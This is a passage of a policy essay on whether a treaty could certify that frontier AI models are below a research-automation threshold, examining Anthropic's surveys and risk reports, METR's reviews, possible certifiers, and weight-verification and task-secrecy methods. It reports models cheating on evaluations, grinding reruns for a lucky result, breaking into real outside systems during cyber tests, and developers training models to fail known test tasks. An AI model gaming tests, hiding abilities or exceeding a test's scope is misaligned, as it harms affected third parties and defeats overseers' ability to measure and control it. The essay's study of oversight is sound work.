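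Choosing whom to survey was harder. Earlier surveys had covered the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 had raised their output by 100 percent, a smaller increase than heavy users had reported in earlier surveys. A company could therefore raise or lower a model's apparent ability by changing whom it surveys, and it could reasonably defend either choice.

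Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected a model that crossed it to get "many", from most or all parts of the company. Five of the 16 answers, or 31 percent, were yes.

Anthropic acknowledged that its case was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It described a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear, and it expected models to cross the threshold soon. It then chose to publish the written risk assessment that crossing the threshold would have required. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that the release was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

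The precaution took little effort, since it mostly meant writing a document. But a treaty body that prohibited a model in the grey zone to be safe would destroy a commercial product.

### METR's review

In its *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, Anthropic drew the broader conclusion from the survey that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". It reasoned that a model that could not replace a junior researcher was far from automating all of a company's research. METR assessed this part of the report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May.

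METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence showed this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

METR's most damaging point concerns the answers that Anthropic staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who saw no chance had to tick the same box as a person who saw a 45 percent chance. If all 16 had privately put the probability of crossing the threshold at 40 percent, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous no, even though a 40 percent chance is not a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in a number.

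METR also found that staff were told in the survey's title and opening lines that it would help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see". Such wording might have nudged staff towards answering no, though METR considered this a minor issue.

The follow-up conversations had a similar weakness. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the conversations could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have noticed. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

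One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate version was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The sample was also so small that even a genuine 0 out of 16 would not have ruled out substantial disagreement among the rest of the staff. If one in six technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still contain none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.833¹⁶). METR also doubts, based on its own experiments on programmers, that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that they could predict how much a much better scaffold would improve a model they had barely used.

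METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automates all of it, for example if people only set the direction and models did the rest. So even a perfect survey showing that a model cannot replace a researcher would not show that it cannot start the feedback loop.

METR's own confidence came largely from outside the report. It had measured Opus 4.6's time horizon itself, and months of public use had passed without a credible account of the model automating an important field of research. This is decent evidence, but a certifier deciding before release would not have had the results of public use, which in effect provided the test that Anthropic's survey could not.

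### From replacing a junior to doubling the pace

Anthropic had already replaced the entry-level threshold in February, when it adopted a new version of its policy with the two conditions it still uses: replacing its whole research staff or roughly doubling the pace of progress. Shortly before the change, Anthropic had written that upcoming models would probably cross the old threshold.

The timing looks bad and the new threshold is plainly higher, but Anthropic's reasons were not frivolous. It had explained that, to know whether it was complying with its own policy, it had to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It also wanted a threshold that marks the early stage of a feedback loop, and a model that can do that job does not necessarily start one. The new threshold resembles the old policy's second, higher level, which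 was for models that dramatically accelerate progress.

Anthropic also kept the safeguard attached to the old threshold but changed the condition that triggers it. It now assesses the risk of sabotage for models that it relies on heavily and that have wide access to its systems, and it found that some of its models already met this description. The new condition depends on how the company uses a model, which is much easier to determine than what the model can do. This was an improvement for Anthropic, but states that want to prohibit a model for its ability cannot make the same change without giving up the idea of a capability threshold.

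In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading company would change the threshold or find a way round it. The company would also treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold, even if it was technically below. Companies may well be right to behave this way, but the same discretion would make a treaty worthless, because each state would expect the others to use it in their own favour.

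### Measuring the pace

The first serious test of the new threshold came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran another staff survey, of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had in February, but this time it did not talk to them.

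Five of 18 respondents (28 percent) answered yes about Mythos Preview, slightly below the 31 percent who had answered yes about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. But Mythos Preview was much stronger by nearly every other measure. The two groups were small and the questions may have differed a little, so the comparison alone proves nothing. Still, if the share of yes answers does not rise when the model gets much better, it is hard to see how a survey like this could set a legal threshold. Respondents may expect more of a junior researcher once a model can do the easy parts of the job.

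Anthropic measured the pace of progress using its own version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. It drew one straight line through the scores of its leading models up to a chosen date and another through the scores after that date, then divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast as before.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models Anthropic took as the turning point. If a treaty had prohibited a doubling, Anthropic would have been just below the limit at 1.86 and far above it at 4.3. Measurement at the top of the scale was also imprecise, because few benchmarks are hard enough to distinguish a model like Mythos Preview from slightly better or worse ones. Outsiders also noticed the jump, and *Over eight months of progress in two* treats it as the possible start of a faster trend.

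Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up. It denied that AI had caused a doubling, for four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic called this its best evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the advances were secret.

It also pointed out that the measurement is retrospective. A rise in scores up to Mythos Preview reflects earlier models' help in building it, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This is true, and it makes the pace of progress an awkward legal trigger, because evidence that AI had caused the rise would have counted against the earlier models and not the new one.

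Another reason was a calculation based on staff reports that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average, as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that this speeds up progress by much less than four times, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

That claim implies a rough figure for the acceleration. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power *e* of productivity, and doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, then 40ᵉ = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress about 1.3 times as fast (4⁰·¹⁹). But if *e* were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace, and Anthropic would have been at its threshold. Whether the company had reached its threshold therefore depends on the value of *e*, which nobody outside the company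 can check.

The survey behind the fourfold figure is just as hard to check. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research complained that almost nothing about the survey is public, although it was close to the only direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Redwood Research considered Anthropic's statements consistent with a very radical situation.

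The last reason was that several early claims of major discoveries by Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when Anthropic investigated them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic admitted that it had investigated only claims that made the model look good, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had pointed out.

Anthropic's finding on the other condition, replacing the research staff, was the judgement of one official, its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching the work. Anthropic illustrated it with failures that a careful junior researcher would avoid. In one, the model reran identical code in about 160 experiments, most of them named "grind" or similar, to get a lucky measurement. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software behaves, and ran the one-line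 test that settled the question only after someone asked it to.

These examples are persuasive, but Anthropic chose them, and they do not establish how often the model fails. An outside test reported in the same document had more mixed results. Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, where Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to devise, implement and test those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it was overconfident and tested its ideas too little. The testers regarded the result as a lower bound because the time limit was severe.

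Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, and that it held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### The model nobody outside could use

By July the task-based tests had no part in the decision. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it reported their results only so that readers could compare models. It based its finding on everyday use of the model, the index, and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic withheld most of the internal measures "for competitive reasons", but summarised them as showing a real acceleration, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, that fell short of a sustained doubling.

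Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered its models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company again found that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI help.

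The report also disclosed a model called Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for its own coding and other work and did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it never intends to sell.

How much better Model 2 is depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, worth about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview. A treaty with its limit at 60 percent on the second test would have prohibited Model 2, while one that used the index would have seen an ordinary small update. Mowshowitz's guess is that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal work and did not bother with the general skills that the index rewards. That seems plausible, and it would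 mean that a general index is least informative about the models that matter most for a limit on AI research ability. (The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that the other test is not very steady either.)

Model 2 also lacked the evidence that had reassured METR in May, because the public had not spent months using it. A company can use a model to speed up its own research without selling it, and may prefer not to sell it because competitors could use it for the same purpose. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can ask for an outside review of these risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for this report.

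A later finding, on Claude Mythos 5.1, gave the same two grounds: Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, and did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. METR's October estimate then put the pace of progress at Anthropic at about double the earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate does not strictly contradict the finding, because METR's range began at 1.3, METR chose its own baseline period, and Anthropic's threshold also depends on how long the acceleration lasts and whether it is likely to continue. But even if nobody had misled it, a state that had accepted the August finding would have had reason to feel misled three months after the date the finding covered.

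### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its High level for self-improvement, although Sol had handled the last stage of training a smaller model. METR, an outside tester, evaluated Sol before release, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but could not measure a reliable time horizon because the model cheated. METR had to rely on other evidence and make an informed judgement, much as Anthropic's official had when measurement failed.

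OpenAI's threshold is also hard to compare with Anthropic's. If the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High did as much work as the researcher being assisted, the two would get about twice as much done as the researcher alone. The median respondent in Anthropic's February survey thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their output. If that figure were accurate, Opus 4.6 would be around OpenAI's High level, even though Anthropic found it below its own entry-level threshold and OpenAI later found the newer Sol below High. METR's doubts about such surveys are a good reason not to rely on the figure. But two governments using these policies could easily have disagreed about all three findings without either acting in bad faith.

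The evidence Google DeepMind published in 2025 was a score on its one test of AI research ability. Outsiders can examine a benchmark score more easily than a conversation with staff, though this one rose almost fivefold when the company allowed several attempts. If its models saturate the test, the company may well use the same sort of internal evidence as Anthropic, which its policy allows.

### How a rival would read the record

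A hostile reader could have used Anthropic's documents from February to argue that Opus 4.6 was above the threshold. The model had passed most of the tests. In the best scaffold, it had done more than a week of expert work on the chip task. Nearly a third of the staff surveyed had first said that the model could replace a junior researcher, now or soon, and had changed their minds only after the company contacted them. Anthropic could not say how far below the threshold the model was. I think Anthropic was right that the model was below it, and METR agreed. But a government whose own models were at stake would have been very unlikely to accept a competitor's favourable reading of this evidence.

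By August, such a government would have had less evidence to argue with. Anthropic had moved the tests from the centre of its case to an appendix and relied instead on staff interviews, usage data and the officer's impressions, which no one else could repeat. It had fair reasons for each step. Saturated tests are uninformative, everyday use reveals weaknesses that tests miss, and publishing how it makes progress would help competitors catch up. But together these steps made the finding depend increasingly on trust in Anthropic, at a time when the company was becoming less sure of its conclusion.

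None of this required bad faith, and the stakes were low. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was above the entry-level threshold, it would have had to publish a document that it published anyway. Under a treaty, the same 16 employees would have been answering questions written by their employer, and their answers would have decided whether it could keep its best product.

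## Who could certify that a model is below the line

A government that would not accept Anthropic's interpretation of its own evidence needs someone else to interpret it. The fifth premise is that some certifier can get deep access to the models of competing companies and countries, and that those competitors will accept its findings even when the findings put them at a disadvantage. Such a certifier must be independent of the developer, skilled at testing AI research ability, able to access the actual model, and trusted by governments that distrust each other. No existing body meets all four requirements, and the outsiders with the best access have it because a developer invited them.

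It is also doubtful that anyone can certify a model yet. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to give confident assurances that a system is safe. A treaty certifier's job would be narrower, since it would only have to find that a model is below a stated level on stated tasks. But it would still have to infer this from the model's failures, which are weak evidence.

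### Developers and private evaluators

A developer has the most skill and access for testing its own model, but also the strongest interest in the result. Even an honest developer can miss things. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company came across in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing material for an outside reader.

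Developers do not always have outsiders evaluate AI research ability. According to the online post that proposed a two-month line, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. Self-improvement was the only risk category tracked under OpenAI's framework without a named outside evaluator. METR did test the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release.

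METR has probably done more public work on AI research ability than any other outside body. It can also get competing developers to cooperate, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. All four are American, so their participation is weak evidence about whether a Chinese developer would cooperate.

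*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client's employees would probably have to give up the audit.

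A treaty could solve the authority problem by giving the certifier a legal right of entry. Social ties are harder to remove, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly come from the same small profession. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that at most tens of thousands of people, and perhaps only thousands, have skills relevant to frontier development. Excluding everyone with a friend at a leading developer might leave the certifier without competent testers.

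Other private evaluators have similar problems. Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies give outsiders pre-release access voluntarily. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* finds that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's own testing centre all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

### National institutes and their network

That government centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. It tests models before release under agreements with developers. The Next Web reports that developers can withdraw from these agreements at any time and that CAISI has no power to delay or block a model. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

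More money and legal powers would make CAISI a credible certifier for American companies, but they would do little to persuade China. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls that keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centres, so a finding that a Chinese model is above the line would look to China like another trade measure.

UK AISI has done some of the most useful research on the methods a certifier would need, including the work on computing budgets and on models that hide their abilities. It is independent of the leading developers, but it belongs to a close ally of the United States. Chinese researchers helped write one of the more careful definitions of the prohibited ability. The nearest Chinese counterpart to UK AISI and CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began as a network of existing institutions. Washington would object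 to a Chinese state tester for the same reason that Beijing would object to CAISI.

Several institutes could test models together to dilute national interests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of institutes would oversee audits of models, security and management, and could pause development. The paper lists institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A network with these members would consist of the US and its allies, and its verdicts on Chinese models would mean little until China joined. IFP recommends that countries with institutes start working together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify agreements.

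Scholefield and colleagues also note that experts from 33 countries contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety in 2025. This is mildly encouraging, but contributors to a report can describe a disagreement without resolving it, while a certifier has to decide whether a model is below the line.

### A UN-linked body or paired testing

A new institution linked to the United Nations, like the one that leaders asked states to explore in September 2026, would probably be the most widely accepted, because countries with no frontier developer would have a say in it. But it would start with no testers, tasks or track record, and would have to recruit from the companies it was supposed to check. If its members could delay a finding by disputing it in committee, models' time horizons might double before it reached a verdict.

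Under paired testing, American testers would examine Chinese models and Chinese testers would examine American ones. Each government would rely on its own staff, so the treaty would not need a neutral party. As rivals, both sides would also have an incentive to find hidden abilities in each other's models.

The same incentive could lead them to report successes that never happened. A success should therefore count only if a third team can repeat it on the same weights, using the testers' prompt, scaffold and settings. No such check exists for a failure, so the home side's finding that a model is below the line should count for little.

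Using both a rival team and a neutral one would reduce false passes. If each team independently overlooked 30 percent of the models above the line, only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because a model that gets past one team's methods is likely to get past the other's.

| Certifier | Independence from the developer | Skill at testing AI research | Access | Acceptable to a rival state? |
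|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Highest | Complete | No |
| A private evaluator such as METR | Partial | High, with few staff | By invitation | Doubtful if it comes from the other side |
| CAISI | Good, but not from the US government | Moderate | Voluntary agreements | Not to China |
| UK AISI | Good | High, especially on elicitation | Voluntary agreements | Mostly to allies |
| A Chinese state tester | Depends on the government's stake in the developer | Hard for outsiders to judge | Potentially complete at home | Not to the United States |
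| A network of institutes | Mixed | High if members pool staff | Whatever its members have | Only if China joins |
| A UN-linked body | Potentially high | It would have to recruit | Whatever the treaty grants | Most likely |
| Paired testing | High, with a bias towards a ban | High | Whatever the treaty grants | Yes for bans it can repeat, less so for passes |

IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could try paired testing there on an old model that neither side minds exposing.

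### What METR could see and publish

The value of any certifier's finding depends on what the certifier may look at and what it may say afterwards. METR is the best available example because it has reviewed Anthropic's work under several sets of terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the redactions would mislead the public.

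Anthropic kept a general right to veto publication of METR's May 2026 review, which found the company's staff survey inadequate, and of the later version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It redacted nothing from either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, was based only on the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic could also veto this review or redact any part of it, but it asked only for minor changes, and the conclusions stayed the same.

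The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a mistake in measuring those abilities matters a great deal.

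On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators need, among other things, expertise in how tests can go wrong and independence, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Evaluators who work on the company's computers depend on it operationally to some degree.

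| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The risk report and some non-public material | General veto | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026, pace of AI research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

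Anthropic cut nothing when it had the most control and a great deal when it had less, probably because METR saw many more secrets in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes work equal to about two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews and internal data on training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. In general, a certifier that learns more about how a company makes progress can publish less of its evidence.

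A veto causes a different problem, because readers may never hear of a review that the company blocks. The May and October reviews were critical, which suggests that Anthropic was not using its veto to suppress criticism. But a rival government could not know how many other reviews, if any, Anthropic had blocked. The right to disclose redactions is therefore very valuable to a certifier. METR had that right in November, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

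Access also changed what METR concluded. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of this claim, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

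METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models up to July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a treaty with a limit of 2, a state that read only the public version would have thought the company was safely below the limit.

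Even with this access, METR could not determine how much progress had sped up. By Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A treaty certifier would need that access most of all, to check models like Anthropic's Model 2.

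Other companies keep some control too. OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines four levels of assurance that can be used to compare such arrangements. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up against a developer trying to deceive the auditor. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the top level. METR's work at Anthropic is well short of that because it depends on the company's honesty about what exists.

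For an embedded team to act as a certifier, the treaty would at least have to guarantee it:

- access to every frontier model the developer holds, including unreleased ones, and permission to fine-tune them;
- the right to publish its finding without consent, and to say what kind of evidence it has left out;
- funding and equipment that the developer can't withdraw;
- a way for the other states to inspect the unredacted evidence.

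The last condition would be the hardest to agree on. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers, and it would want to keep that information from a rival state in particular.

### Proving which weights are in use

A developer could submit one model for testing and use another. A fingerprint identifies a file of weights, but it does not show which file a data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart propose checking this with secure hardware called a trusted execution environment. The chip computes the fingerprint of the weights and code it has loaded, then signs the result with a secret key stored inside it. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

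Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this technology. The weak point is the secret key, because anybody who extracted it could sign false statements. Extracting it would be difficult for a company trying to cheat its customers, but a state with months to take the chips apart in its own laboratories might manage it.

Inspectors could also use a simpler check. The data centre would record its models' inputs and outputs, and inspectors would rerun a random sample with the certified weights. If a different model produced 1 percent of the recorded outputs, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The check works only if the records are complete. Scher and Thiergart describe similar reruns for checking training, and say these reruns require a data centre that every party trusts not to leak the work.

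Developers also often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and each compressed version has its own fingerprint. The certifier would have to record every fingerprint and check that each version came from the tested model.

### Testing without taking the weights

The certifier needs the model's weights to fine-tune it, but no developer would willingly send them to a rival. Testing on the developer's own machines keeps the weights there, but it also lets the developer interfere with the test and watch what the testers do.

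A certifier could test a developer's encrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that runs only software both sides have approved. The certifier would get the results without being able to copy the weights. If the results were only a pass or a fail on each of 120 tasks, at most 120 bits would leave the machine. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits, so even a malicious test could leak almost none of it.

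The certifier needs more than a list of passes and fails, because the list doesn't show whether the model cheated. METR had to read what GPT-5.6 Sol had done to learn how often it cheated. Reviewers from both sides would therefore have to read transcripts inside the facility and leave without copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might eventually do this checking, but they say this would require favourable advances in the technology.

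They expected minimal versions of secure testing to arrive soon. A more tamper-resistant design would pair each AI chip with a secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip's secrets if anyone opens it. In 2024 they estimated that one version could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. In 2026, IFP was still recommending that the United States build test sites for such hardware and a fully verifiable data centre. Policy on access is also at an early stage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew mainly on three workshops and expert consultations.

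Until the hardware is ready, physical access can replace some of it. The states could build a facility on neutral ground, buy the chips at random from ordinary stock, and let both sides guard the building. The developer would bring the weights on an encrypted drive and watch inspectors destroy every copy afterwards. States could start on this with existing technology, although both sides would need to trust the host country to an unusual degree.

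The facility would also have to protect people outside it. In a test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was standard for its cybersecurity tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If an American model did this to a Chinese company during a treaty test, it might put an end to treaty testing.

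Cutting off internet access during tests would prevent most such incidents, and UK AISI no longer allows access as standard. But it could also make a model look less capable than it is, because researchers constantly look up papers and download software. To limit this problem, the certifier would have to store local copies of what a project is likely to need. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method ran without internet access, so offline testing is feasible for at least some AI research.

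### Keeping the tasks secret

To avoid a prohibition, a developer who knows the tasks can train its model to fail them. Suppose the certifier draws 120 tasks at random from a pool of 600 for each test. On average, 24 of the tasks in a second test will also have been in the first, where the developer could have seen them. The developer could train a model that can solve 60 percent of the tasks to fail those 24. If it still solved 60 percent of the rest, it would score 48 percent, which would make it legal under a treaty that prohibits models that solve more than half the tasks.

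The certifier could prevent this by using each task only once, and the pool would then last for five tests. With four people per task at $100 an hour, as assumed earlier, timing people on 600 two-month projects would cost about $80 million, nearly the annual budget that IFP wants for CAISI. Testing every developer's model in the same week would let the certifier use one set of tasks for all of them.

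Keeping the tasks secret conflicts with the rule that both sides approve everything that runs on the secure hardware. A developer's government would be reluctant to admit a sealed package of tasks written by its rival. It could instead approve the software that loads the tasks and rely on the hardware to stop anything else from leaving. The certifier could also publish a fingerprint of the task file before the test and reveal the tasks after retiring them. Everyone could then check that the certifier had not changed the tasks to get the result it wanted.

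The two sides would still have to agree that the tasks are fair without having read them. Each side could write half of the pool, and the certifier could test an open-weight model on both halves. If the model passed 40 percent of the American tasks and 15 percent of the Chinese ones, the halves would not be equally difficult. This check is only partial, because halves that are equally hard for an old model may not be for a new one.

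These steps use existing techniques, and the fingerprints are routine. Task writers are harder to control than files, because a few hundred people would know what is in the pool and a developer could hire one of them.

### Models that nobody presents

All of these methods assume that a developer submits its model for testing. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its own report. A company or state that wanted to keep a prohibited model could choose not to disclose it.

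Searching for hidden data centres helps detect models trained in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified which buildings held the chips for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments could find more. If states also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the treaty began. This tracking is realistic because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

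Looking for buildings doesn't help if the prohibited model runs in a declared data centre next to legal ones. Small projects are also hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Someone could develop a better method at that scale and then apply it to a certified model.

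People who know about a hidden model are therefore among the certifier's best sources. Scher points to a US programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On those terms, an informant whose report led to a $1 billion fine for hiding a model would receive at least $100 million. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which would matter most where reporting to a foreign body counts as treason.

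Whistleblowing is the most mature of the proposed solutions because it needs no new technology, but it becomes less reliable as fewer people know about a hidden model. If each of 500 staff who know has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the model in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). With ten staff, it is just under 10 percent. A laboratory that has automated most of its research, which is what the treaty is meant to prevent, could keep a model secret with far fewer people.

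Inspectors can make up for some of this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for AI developers. Inspectors could also test a company's public models for gains that its declared research doesn't explain, since a hidden model might have contributed to those gains. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and states may not want to reveal what their spies have learned.

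### Cost, secrecy and espionage

The difficulty with embedded inspectors is finding people who are good enough to do the work and whom developers have not already hired. Money is the weakest objection. METR's autumn assessment took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, so two such assessments a year at each of 15 developers would need 16 or 17 full-time people. Testing the models would cost much more, but even $80 million for tasks is little compared with the cost of a frontier model.

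Companies can reasonably object that inspectors would see trade secrets. Governments already accept this in other industries, and Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors usually work for the bank's own government. If an inspector at Anthropic reported to an international body, Chinese officials might read the evidence. Letting foreign inspectors read evidence only on site, under the host's supervision, would reduce the danger, though they could still remember useful ideas.

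Espionage is a more serious problem for paired testing because information leaks in both directions. A rival's testers would see the other side's best model answer hundreds of difficult problems and could train their own model on the answers. IFP already wants US agencies to help companies stop foreign competitors from training on the outputs of ordinary products. Keeping the test transcripts inside the facility would prevent most of this leakage.

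The testers would have secrets to protect too. A Chinese team could get the most out of an American model by using its own best scaffold and fine-tuning methods, but the Americans might then learn how these work. The team might use weaker ones instead, which would reduce the main advantage of paired testing. Once both governments trust the chips, secure hardware could hide the scaffold from the host just as it hides the weights from the testers.

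## How the line would work as law

Even if rival states have a certifier they trust and a test that is usually right, the treaty must still specify what happens when a model scores above the line, who has to prove what, who may change the test later, and when testing takes place. Timing is awkward because testers can only examine a model that somebody has already built.

### Stopping a model before it exists

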